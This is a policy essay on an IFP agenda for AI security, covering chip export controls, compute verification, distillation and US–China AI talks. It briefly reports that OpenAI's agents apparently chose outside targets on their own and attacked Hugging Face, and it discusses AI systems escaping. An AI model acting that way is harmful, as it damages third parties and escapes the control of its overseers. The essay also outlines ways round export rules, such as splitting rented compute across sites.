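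IFP proposes that the CDC spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens. Laboratories would read the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and patients. Unlike ordinary tests, which look for a known virus, this method could find one nobody had seen before, including an engineered one. The system would also detect natural outbreaks, so it would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. But an early warning is useful only if masks and medicines are available, so IFP also wants steady funding for stockpiles and factories.

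Both kinds of defence take years to build, and IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would double about seven times during IFP's other main cyber proposal, a three-year programme to find and fix flaws in open-source code.

### Foreign trust, private donors and time

A Chinese official might reasonably distrust a verification tool that the US government had paid for. IFP's plan makes this worse by asking intelligence agencies to look for weaknesses in the pilot data centres, since an agency that found a weakness might prefer to keep it secret and use it. IFP concedes that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence, and would ideally have other governments take part or at least observe, but it puts speed first.

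How much foreign distrust matters depends on the tool. China could build its own power meter from a published design, so it would not matter who paid for the research. But to rely on a signed report from an American chip, China would have to trust the manufacturer. Funders worried about foreign trust should therefore favour simple, open designs that each side can build for itself.

The United States and the United Kingdom jointly held prize challenges for privacy technology, which drew 76 entries and awarded $157,000 to 12 papers in the first phase, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. A similar contest with China would be politically much harder. But it is at least conceivable, because the US and Chinese governments planned a November 2026 discussion about sharing ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's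 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Another objection is that private donors could pay for all this. IFP agrees that if philanthropy fills the gap, NSF should spend its limited money elsewhere. Donors could easily afford a few prizes and racks, and they could start sooner than an agency waiting for Congress. But they would struggle to do work that involves classified information, such as testing a site against known foreign hacking methods. AI companies that donated would also be paying for tools meant to check their own behaviour, and they might favour the weaker ones.

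The most serious objection is that the money may arrive too late. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the industry will probably not reach level 5 before AI research crosses important thresholds of automation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. ZPrize took about nine months from launch to awards, so a prize launched in early 2027 could produce results before then. Nevo envisages a national security effort lasting two to three years, which would finish in 2029 or later even if it started in January 2027.

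OpenAI's date is a goal, and automation may well take longer. In that case, a slow project that starts now would still finish in time to be useful. If OpenAI meets its goal, the government would have to rely on whatever tools existed by then, so it should first fund test hardware and prizes, which are also the cheapest items on IFP's list.

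## Export controls and the US lead

If the US government asked American developers to slow a dangerous line of research, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The Institute for Progress therefore wants a larger American lead. With that lead, companies could move compute from automated research to safety work, and infrastructure operators could fix their systems before foreign models could attack them. US diplomats would also have more to bargain with.

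The plan relies on Chinese factories making fewer AI chips without advanced machines, and on Chinese developers being unable to make up the difference without American chips. With less compute, those developers would train weaker models and take longer to match American ones. IFP estimates that the United States can produce 50–100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only about 10 times as much, and that it is about 8 months ahead in model capability. IFP cites only "forthcoming work" for the tenfold figure, so outsiders can't yet check it.

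### Chip-making machines

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. China can't buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it can still buy many of the next best, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. IFP considers DUV immersion machines the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses them widely on its 7-nanometre production lines, and China has no equivalent of its own for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

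The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to anywhere in China. It would also name five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and automatically cover their subsidiaries, so they could not avoid the controls by opening a factory under a new name. Most of the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The April text gave allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the US would extend its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 with the deadline unchanged, allies would have until the end of May 2027.

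A sales ban doesn't remove the machines already in Chinese factories, which can keep producing chips as long as somebody maintains them. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped them, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version congressional leaders accepted in December only requires them to get US permission first. If the Commerce Department granted permission freely, existing factories could run much as before. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has a strong reason to apply.

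### From fifty times to ten

A fairly small leak is enough to explain the drop from a 50-fold advantage in production to a tenfold one in access. As an illustration, suppose American and allied factories make 50 units of compute for every unit China makes, and that all of it ends up in the United States or China. If *x* of the 50 units reach China, the American advantage is

(50 − *x*) / (1 + *x*).

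The US advantage falls to 10-fold when *x* is about 3.6, which means 7% of the American-controlled supply leaks to China. China would then get almost four-fifths of its compute from the leak. If the advantage started at 100-fold, 8% would have to leak to reduce it to 10-fold.

The real proportions will differ, because other countries buy chips too and old chips stay in use. But the calculation shows why reducing leaks would increase the US advantage more than making more chips would. Halving the leak would raise the advantage from 10 times to about 17, while making a tenth more chips would raise it only to about 11. IFP identifies four leaks: approved sales, rented computing, smuggling, and chips that foundries make for intermediaries.

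### Approved sales

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export certain AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of roughly 16,000.

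Under the rule's Federal Register text, a seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The volume cap is loose. If Americans bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, which would leave the United States only a two-to-one advantage in that chip. But the cap tightens without any action by BIS as American customers move to newer models.

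Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records reported by Lau and colleagues. That is more than four times the 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus data centre held at one point. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The exports remain legal, so although they seem to be mostly on hold, a change in company policy could let them go ahead.

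The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and anything comparable. As described, it would not cover the H200, which is one generation older. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would mostly prevent a reversal of existing policy.

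Another part of the bill might give Congress a say in H200 sales. As introduced in the House, it would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, but an override seems at least possible, since a committee voted 42–2 for the bill in January (Roll Call (2026), in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*).

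### Rented chips

Chinese developers can use chips without owning them or bringing them into China. The White House asserted that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, and IFP says US rules allowed this kind of access.

An interim BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. The rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a supplier to obtain a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and about twenty other countries. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Operators already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.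 BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The limit is therefore low enough to cover frontier training runs.

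It would restrict automated research less, because AI agents can run many small experiments separately. BIS adds up chips at different data centres only if the sites share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese developer might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and give each site its own experiments. To count all 7,000 chips together, BIS would have to show that the sites were linked.

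The rule also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. If an operator can't or won't say who owns a customer, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Chips used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, are exempt, but BIS would need something like compute verification to be sure that nobody was also using them for AI research.

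BIS regulates the chips and only indirectly regulates renting them out. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let Commerce require licenses for remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The current text of the AI OVERWATCH Act also has provisions on remote access. The White House helped add them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

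### Smuggling, location checks and a chip registry

A smuggler typically buys chips through a company in a third country and then moves them to China. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of smuggling. American-owned buyers there don't need a licence if the seller reports the recipient, its owner, the destination and the number of chips every month.

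Those reports could supply part of the chip registry that IFP wants BIS to keep. Chipmakers would record who buys their chips and BIS would collect the records, which would also help intelligence analysts count foreign chips. The registry would cover only American chips. IFP assumes that tighter equipment controls would leave American companies making virtually all AI chips, but until then the registry would omit Huawei's chips.

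A registry can say where a chip should be, and a location check can test whether it is there. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. One possible mechanism uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
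3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must then be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled or just switched off, and someone has to inspect the site in person to find out.

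Nvidia and other chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would make some cloud companies outside the United States adopt software that can track processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although it doesn't show that the software would still work if an operator tried to spoof it.

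Even with perfect location tracking, BIS can't tell who is using a chip. A chip that never leaves Malaysia passes every location check even if a laboratory in Beijing is using it remotely. Governments in the region could help address this problem. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

### Chips made for intermediaries

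A Chinese company could also have its own AI chip made abroad by setting up a design firm in a third country, describing the chip as something harmless, and ordering it from a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC. To prevent this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January 2025, requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless somebody shows otherwise.

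In August, IFP wrote that the government was choosing not to enforce these rules. In April, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) notice had given chip designers more time to apply for approved status, moving the deadline to the end of December. Applicants may then count as authorised for another 180 days, so foundries may be able to accept some designers before BIS has finished vetting them.

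The November rule is stricter because it removes two ways of overcoming the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, certain other restricted countries, or one of the five countries with a higher diversion risk. Foundries must check where both the designer and its ultimate parent are located, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the restriction by using an office in Singapore. The rule also rescinded the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights.

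### The defence bill

The sponsors of the three bills are trying to pass them as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The Senate's version included all three, and the House's had nothing comparable. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose approval the sponsors still needed to put the bills in the final text. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released that text and neither chamber had voted on it.

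Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of becoming law. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. By mid-November the administration had commented on the three new bills without endorsing them.

### Electricity and permits

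AI chips need electricity, and China generated more than twice as much as the United States last year and is expanding its system much faster. IFP cites a projection that data centres could use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits, which also requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). It sets a general two-year limit on environmental impact statements and shortens the time for many lawsuits to 150 days, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The law may not overcome local opposition. When IFP wrote,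 New York had paused permits for the largest data centres and fourteen states were considering moratoria. IFP would instead create industrial zones in communities that volunteer, with legally guaranteed benefits such as tax revenue or school funding.

### How far ahead the United States is

IFP puts the historical lag of Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) behind the best models at 8 months. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about 4 months for open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

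These figures measure different things. The lag of open models is only a rough guide to China's position, since Chinese developers may keep their best models closed and developers elsewhere also release open ones. The lag on cyber tasks is the most useful figure for someone protecting a power grid, but it may be larger or smaller than the lag in other fields, such as mathematics.

None of the three shows the lag in automated AI research. To measure that lag, officials would need to compare the models that developers use internally and how well those models run experiments. Public tests could overstate or understate the lag, depending on which country's companies hold back their best models for longer.

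The difference between 4 and 8 months matters for policy. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic would take up almost a third of an 8-month lead but well over half of a 4-month one. The AI Futures Project has suggested making companies wait nine months before using a new model for research, which would use up either lead unless Chinese developers accepted the same delay.

### What a compute advantage is worth in months

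IFP estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, so training an equally good model takes at most a tenth of the compute it took a year earlier. This allows a rough, illustrative check on IFP's 8-month figure. Suppose both countries know the same training methods, but the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. After a year of tenfold improvement, the follower can train the model that the leader can train today, so a tenfold compute advantage puts the leader about 12 months ahead.

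The follower's compute will probably grow during that year as well, which shortens the wait. If *R* is the compute advantage and *g* is the yearly growth in what the follower can do, counting both better methods and more chips, then

lead in months = 12 × log *R* / log *g*.

The table gives the result for three assumed growth rates.

| Compute advantage | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
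| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 50 times | 43 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 24 months | 16 months |

The last column combines tenfold better methods with a tripling of the follower's compute. The result matches IFP's 8 months, though partly by luck, since the tripling is an assumption. It also fits IFP's estimate that a 100-fold advantage would add "several months" to the lead. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of months, whether from 1 to 10 times or from 10 to 100.

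Automated research could raise or lower these numbers. If it made efficiency improve a hundredfold a year in both countries, a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of only 6 months. If American companies found the improvements and kept them secret, Chinese developers would improve more slowly and the lead would grow. So the value of chip controls depends partly on whether companies can protect their research methods as well as their model weights.

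### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's wishes, to copy that model's abilities. A developer opens many accounts, sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and collects the answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning would.

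IFP reports that stopping distillation could add about 7 months to the American lead, and thinks that adding tighter chip controls could extend the lead to over two years in the best case. The 7 months come from a US industry estimate, and American companies benefit from a high number because they want protection from copying. In the illustrative model above, efficiency improves tenfold a year, so 7 months is equivalent to almost four times as much compute. The estimate therefore implies that distillation saves Chinese developers about three-quarters of the compute they would otherwise need. That is possible if most of a model's useful skills come from reinforcement learning, but it would be a surprisingly large saving.

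A laboratory could produce better evidence by training two copies of a model with equal compute, giving only one of them a stronger model's answers, and comparing them on new problems that resemble real research. If the copy trained on those answers did well only on familiar kinds of question, the 7 months would be an overestimate.

Chip controls also make distillation less effective, because a small model learns less from a much larger teacher. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but a customer banned from OpenAI can go to Anthropic. The companies would catch more of these accounts if they shared account details and patterns of use. But competitors that exchange information and then refuse the same customers can face an antitrust suit.

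IFP proposes a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that sharing this kind of information doesn't break competition law. The FTC and the Justice Department could issue one as guidance, as they did for cybersecurity threats in 2014. Congress could make it law through the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. But the bill offers only an affirmative defence, so a company taken to court would probably have to hand over documents and pay lawyers for months before it could use the protection. IFP wants the bill to require courts to dismiss such cases promptly.

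A broad safe harbour could also protect competitors that agree on prices or shut out a rival, so Congress would have to limit it to information about threats. Senators tried to attach an exemption to the defence bill, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it is not among the three measures that leaders cleared in December.

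Distillation can copy only models that outsiders can use, which gives a company another reason to keep its best model internal.

### Lost sales and Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of the three bills think controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites like weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while American chipmakers lost market share.

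American companies could have spent the revenue from these lost sales on research. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Customers who build their software around Huawei's chips may also be slow to return to American suppliers. China's government denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

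China has its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry and might have built one without export controls, so Huawei's growth doesn't show that the controls backfired. The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much computing they can do. Chips differ from satellites because China can't yet make advanced lithography machines in volume. Equipment controls therefore directly limit China's ability to make its own chips, while chip controls alone push Chinese customers towards Huawei and leave it free to expand. This makes the MATCH Act the most important of the three bills for the long-term lead. It is also the most likely to repeat what happened with satellites, because it would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design American technology out of their machines.

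IFP answers the argument about lost sales by pointing out that chips are scarce, so any chip that goes to China is one that an American company can't use. This holds only as long as American buyers would take every chip on offer.

### Weak enforcement

BIS has struggled to enforce its existing rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, until 23 November 2026, after the case had become a national scandal. The Times also found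 that some of the Chinese companies Commerce had approved as H200 buyers or server assemblers had ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers.

Under the new rules, BIS would also have to investigate who owns data-centre customers around the world, vet chip designers, follow up missing location signals and decide on thousands of repairs to Chinese machines. Writing the controls into law would stop a president from quietly dropping them, but not from enforcing them half-heartedly.

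### Who would use the extra months

A longer US lead over China makes the world safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. IFP expects a longer lead to make it easier for the government and companies to justify moving compute to alignment and security research. But a frontier developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. If OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart, a two-year lead over China gives neither a reason to slow down, and either could use its extra chips to automate research faster.

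Tighter controls could also encourage automated research in China. A developer that can't buy enough chips has more to gain from AI agents that find ways to train models with less compute, and it has less compute to spare for checking the agents' work. The controls may make Beijing less willing to agree to limits on automated research, although Washington could offer to loosen the controls in exchange.

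A pacing threshold that applied to every American developer would deal with domestic rivalry, because no company would fall behind another by obeying it. The accounts of the three bills include no such condition. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a frontier developer to use any of the American lead for safety.

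## Talks with China and work with other countries

A US law that slowed every American developer equally would stop any of them from gaining on the others, but Chinese developers could still catch up. In September, Jay Clayton rejected a pause for this reason. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese officials can make the same argument about American models. Each government might prefer that both slow down but still refuse to go first.

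Monitoring at home also can't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Someone who stole a model's weights would have its capabilities immediately. Others could catch up as training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Progress hopes for a lead of over two years at best, and it estimates that training efficiency improves at least tenfold a year. At that rate, matching a model after two years would take about a hundredth of the compute. The 750 or so advanced chips that a Chinese company may rent without a licence would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations today, but two years from now they could train an equally good model in about two weeks.

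An accident can also cause damage across borders. In July, OpenAI's agents picked their own outside targets. A similar swarm could just as easily attack a hospital in China, and a Chinese swarm could attack one in the US.

### The dialogue since September

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first session on AI in September, during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

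The two governments describe the talks differently. The White House says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence and says they are part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The forum matters more than the name because it makes officials who also negotiate tariffs responsible for AI safety.

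Setting out the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release could miss the models that matter most for automated AI research, which are the ones a company keeps for its own research.

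On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A government can also share only what it knows. In July OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, and no federal law then required it to tell officials. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing could have spent those days wondering whether the US government was responsible. The channel would therefore work much better if US law required companies to report such incidents to the government.

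Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement concerns military operations, so it would not limit how a company uses AI in research.

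The two governments then confirmed 27 November for the next official session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit predate that date, so they don't show whether the session took place or what came of it.

### Shared guidelines and preparation for verification

IFP wants the dialogue to cover common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. It also wants the two governments to discuss verification, including which technologies each country would use and whether they would check each other or let a third party do it. Discussing these subjects would not commit either country to slowing down. IFP treats both as preparation in case the risks rise sharply.

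The guidelines would need thresholds, and IFP gives some examples, though not as actual proposals. A cyber threshold might be an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, such as RSA. A biological threshold might be a system that helps someone make an effective weapon with commercially available equipment costing less than a set amount. A misalignment threshold might be one or more incidents that cause a certain amount of harm.

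The biological threshold looks easiest to agree on, because neither government gains if a small group can cheaply make a virus that spreads worldwide. The encryption threshold would be much harder, because a government that learned to break RSA would have an enormous intelligence advantage and a strong reason to keep the method secret. The negotiators might do better to start with dangers that neither side wants to exploit.

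Guidelines alone also leave room for cheating. IFP warns that each side may claim to be managing the risks while it carries on, since it stands to gain economic or military power by doing so. A simple model shows how good the checks would have to be. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by cheating undetected, *L* what it expects to lose if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

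*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain as much by cheating undetected as it would lose by being caught, a chance of detection just over 50% is enough to deter it. If it thinks that secretly automating research first is worth nine times what it would lose, the chance has to be above 90%. Three hundred random checks would meet that standard if 1% of the logged work broke the rules, since they would find a violation about 95% of the time. But if there were also a 20% chance that all the cheating took place at a site the verifier didn't know about, the overall chance of detection would fall to 76% (0.8 × 0.95).

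The loss may also be small, because one government can't fine another and often the worst it can do is abandon the agreement. Negotiators could raise *L* by linking the agreement to something the other side wants to keep, such as access to chips.

### What nuclear arms control shows

IFP's main precedent for working with a rival is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits and verified them with methods that did not depend on trust. In the early 1970s, each country relied mostly on its own satellites to count the other's missile silos, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles and added on-site inspections. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 in total, and were stationed for years outside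 one of the other's missile factories.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. Biological research is in some ways more like AI research than missiles are, because much of it has peaceful uses, it fits into ordinary buildings, and its purpose is hard to judge from outside.

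A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best model for the incident channel. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The promise needed little verification, because a government that had such an accident would want the other to know it was an accident. A government would have the same reason to report an AI system that escaped and attacked foreign computers, but it might prefer to hide an escape that hurt nobody.

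Missiles are a poor comparison for automated AI research. Inspectors could count missiles, but an experiment run by an AI agent looks much like any other computation. Governments owned the missiles, while private companies own the leading American models and would have to open their buildings and records to inspectors. Missiles also had no commercial use, so limiting them cost the economy nothing.

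By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces, so equal limits left neither far behind. The United States leads China in AI, however, so an equal limit on further progress would preserve that lead. Chinese negotiators would therefore want either a limit that let their companies catch up first or something in return for staying behind.

Arms control talks were also slow. Those on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981 and took six years, including a long break. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. That is a reason to settle the technical questions before anyone needs a treaty, as American scientists did for the satellites later used to detect nuclear tests.

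### What the Seoul commitments show

For shared guidelines, IFP points to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which US and Chinese companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

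As written, this is close to the if-then rule that IFP proposes, and it shows that American and Chinese companies can accept the same text. But only one of the 16 original signatories, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Moonshot AI, which made the best Chinese model when IFP wrote, was not an original signatory.

The companies also chose their own thresholds and could change them. Anthropic, for example, signed in Seoul and has since rewritten its safety policy. Nobody had the right to inspect the companies that signed, and the text did not bind any government. A company could have signed in good faith and still dropped its commitments once a competitor pulled ahead.

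Seoul is therefore a reasonable precedent for writing guidelines, but it gives little reason to expect companies to follow them when that becomes expensive. Governments could build on it by agreeing on the thresholds among themselves, so that a company couldn't change its own. They would still need some of the checks that made the missile treaty work.

### National institutes and foreign data centres

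According to IFP, other countries matter because their own developers will eventually build very capable systems and because American and Chinese developers already use large amounts of compute there. An agreement that covered only data centres in the United States and China would encourage companies to move their most sensitive research abroad.

IFP would start with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each has a national AI institute. IFP wants the network to work on common risk guidelines and verification methods with non-member countries that have similar institutes, including China. Once the institutes agreed on good practice, they would take it to larger international bodies.

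Common testing methods would let governments use each other's results, so Canada would not need to repeat tests that the British and Japanese institutes had already run on a model. The institutes could also try out meters and other checking devices on each other's data centres, which is politically far easier than starting with a Chinese data centre. A member with no frontier developer of its own could host the trusted data centre where verifiers re-run samples of a company's work.

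China might not accept that host as neutral, since most of the members are American allies. It is also building its own partnerships. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

The network lacks four of the five countries that the November export rule singles out for a higher risk of smuggling: Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Thailand, where Moonshot AI allegedly trained Kimi K3. Singapore is the only one of the five that belongs. An agreement on third-country compute would achieve little without the other four.

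Testing institutes also usually have no power to enter a data centre. The host government would have to require operators to record who rents their chips and to admit inspectors. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules are a start, although figures on chip imports and power use don't show who is using the chips. Host countries earn money from data centres and may fear that strict rules will send customers elsewhere, so they would be more willing to adopt them together.

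The United States might be reluctant to cooperate. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. The US might still agree to voluntary work on test methods, but probably not to rules on inspections. CAISI, the American member, would also have only about 22 staff to share the work.

### Do export controls help or hurt the talks?

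IFP believes that a longer lead gives the United States more leverage, and there is some evidence that Beijing badly wants to avoid new export controls. In May 2026, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* listed preventing them among China's aims. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xi did not cancel the summit, and two days after the new rules he broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as Xi's best option for doing so.

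Those who think controls make agreement less likely can point to events of the same week. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules. Beijing could also retaliate by reinstating its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since its suspension of the ban was due to end later in November. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, expected summits to bring no substantive change in relations.

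Controls may also lose their bargaining value as China learns to do without American chips. Chinese commentators argue that more curbs only speed up self-sufficiency, Asia Times reported. They have an interest in making the controls look futile, but Bessent also described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as China builds up its own chip industry. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, offering to sell more H200s would win few concessions. Offering to ease controls on chip-making machines might win more, but the machines would also do more to shorten the American lead.

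So far, controls do not seem to have stopped China from talking about AI, but they have not led to a limit on automated research either. Xi's warm welcome is weak evidence that controls give the US leverage over AI in particular, because he also wanted to protect the trade truce, which comes up for renewal on 10 January, and to influence American policy on Taiwan. A Chinese offer to accept checks on some data centres in return for relief from a particular control would be better evidence.

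Holding the AI talks inside the trade consultations makes such a deal easier to arrange, since Bessent and He can discuss both halves of it. But a quarrel over chips or minerals could then end the AI talks too. The two countries should keep the incident channel out of this bargaining, because they would need it most when relations were bad.

Using controls to keep a lead also conflicts with using them as leverage, because a control protects the lead only while it stays in force but is useful in a negotiation only if the United States might lift it. The three chip bills that their sponsors want in the defence act would make controls harder for a president to drop. That would reassure anyone who fears that Trump will trade them for farm purchases, but leave his negotiators with less to offer. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for strict controls when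 they take over Congress in January. Democrats could keep some bargaining power by letting a president relax a control only in exchange for limits that inspectors can check.
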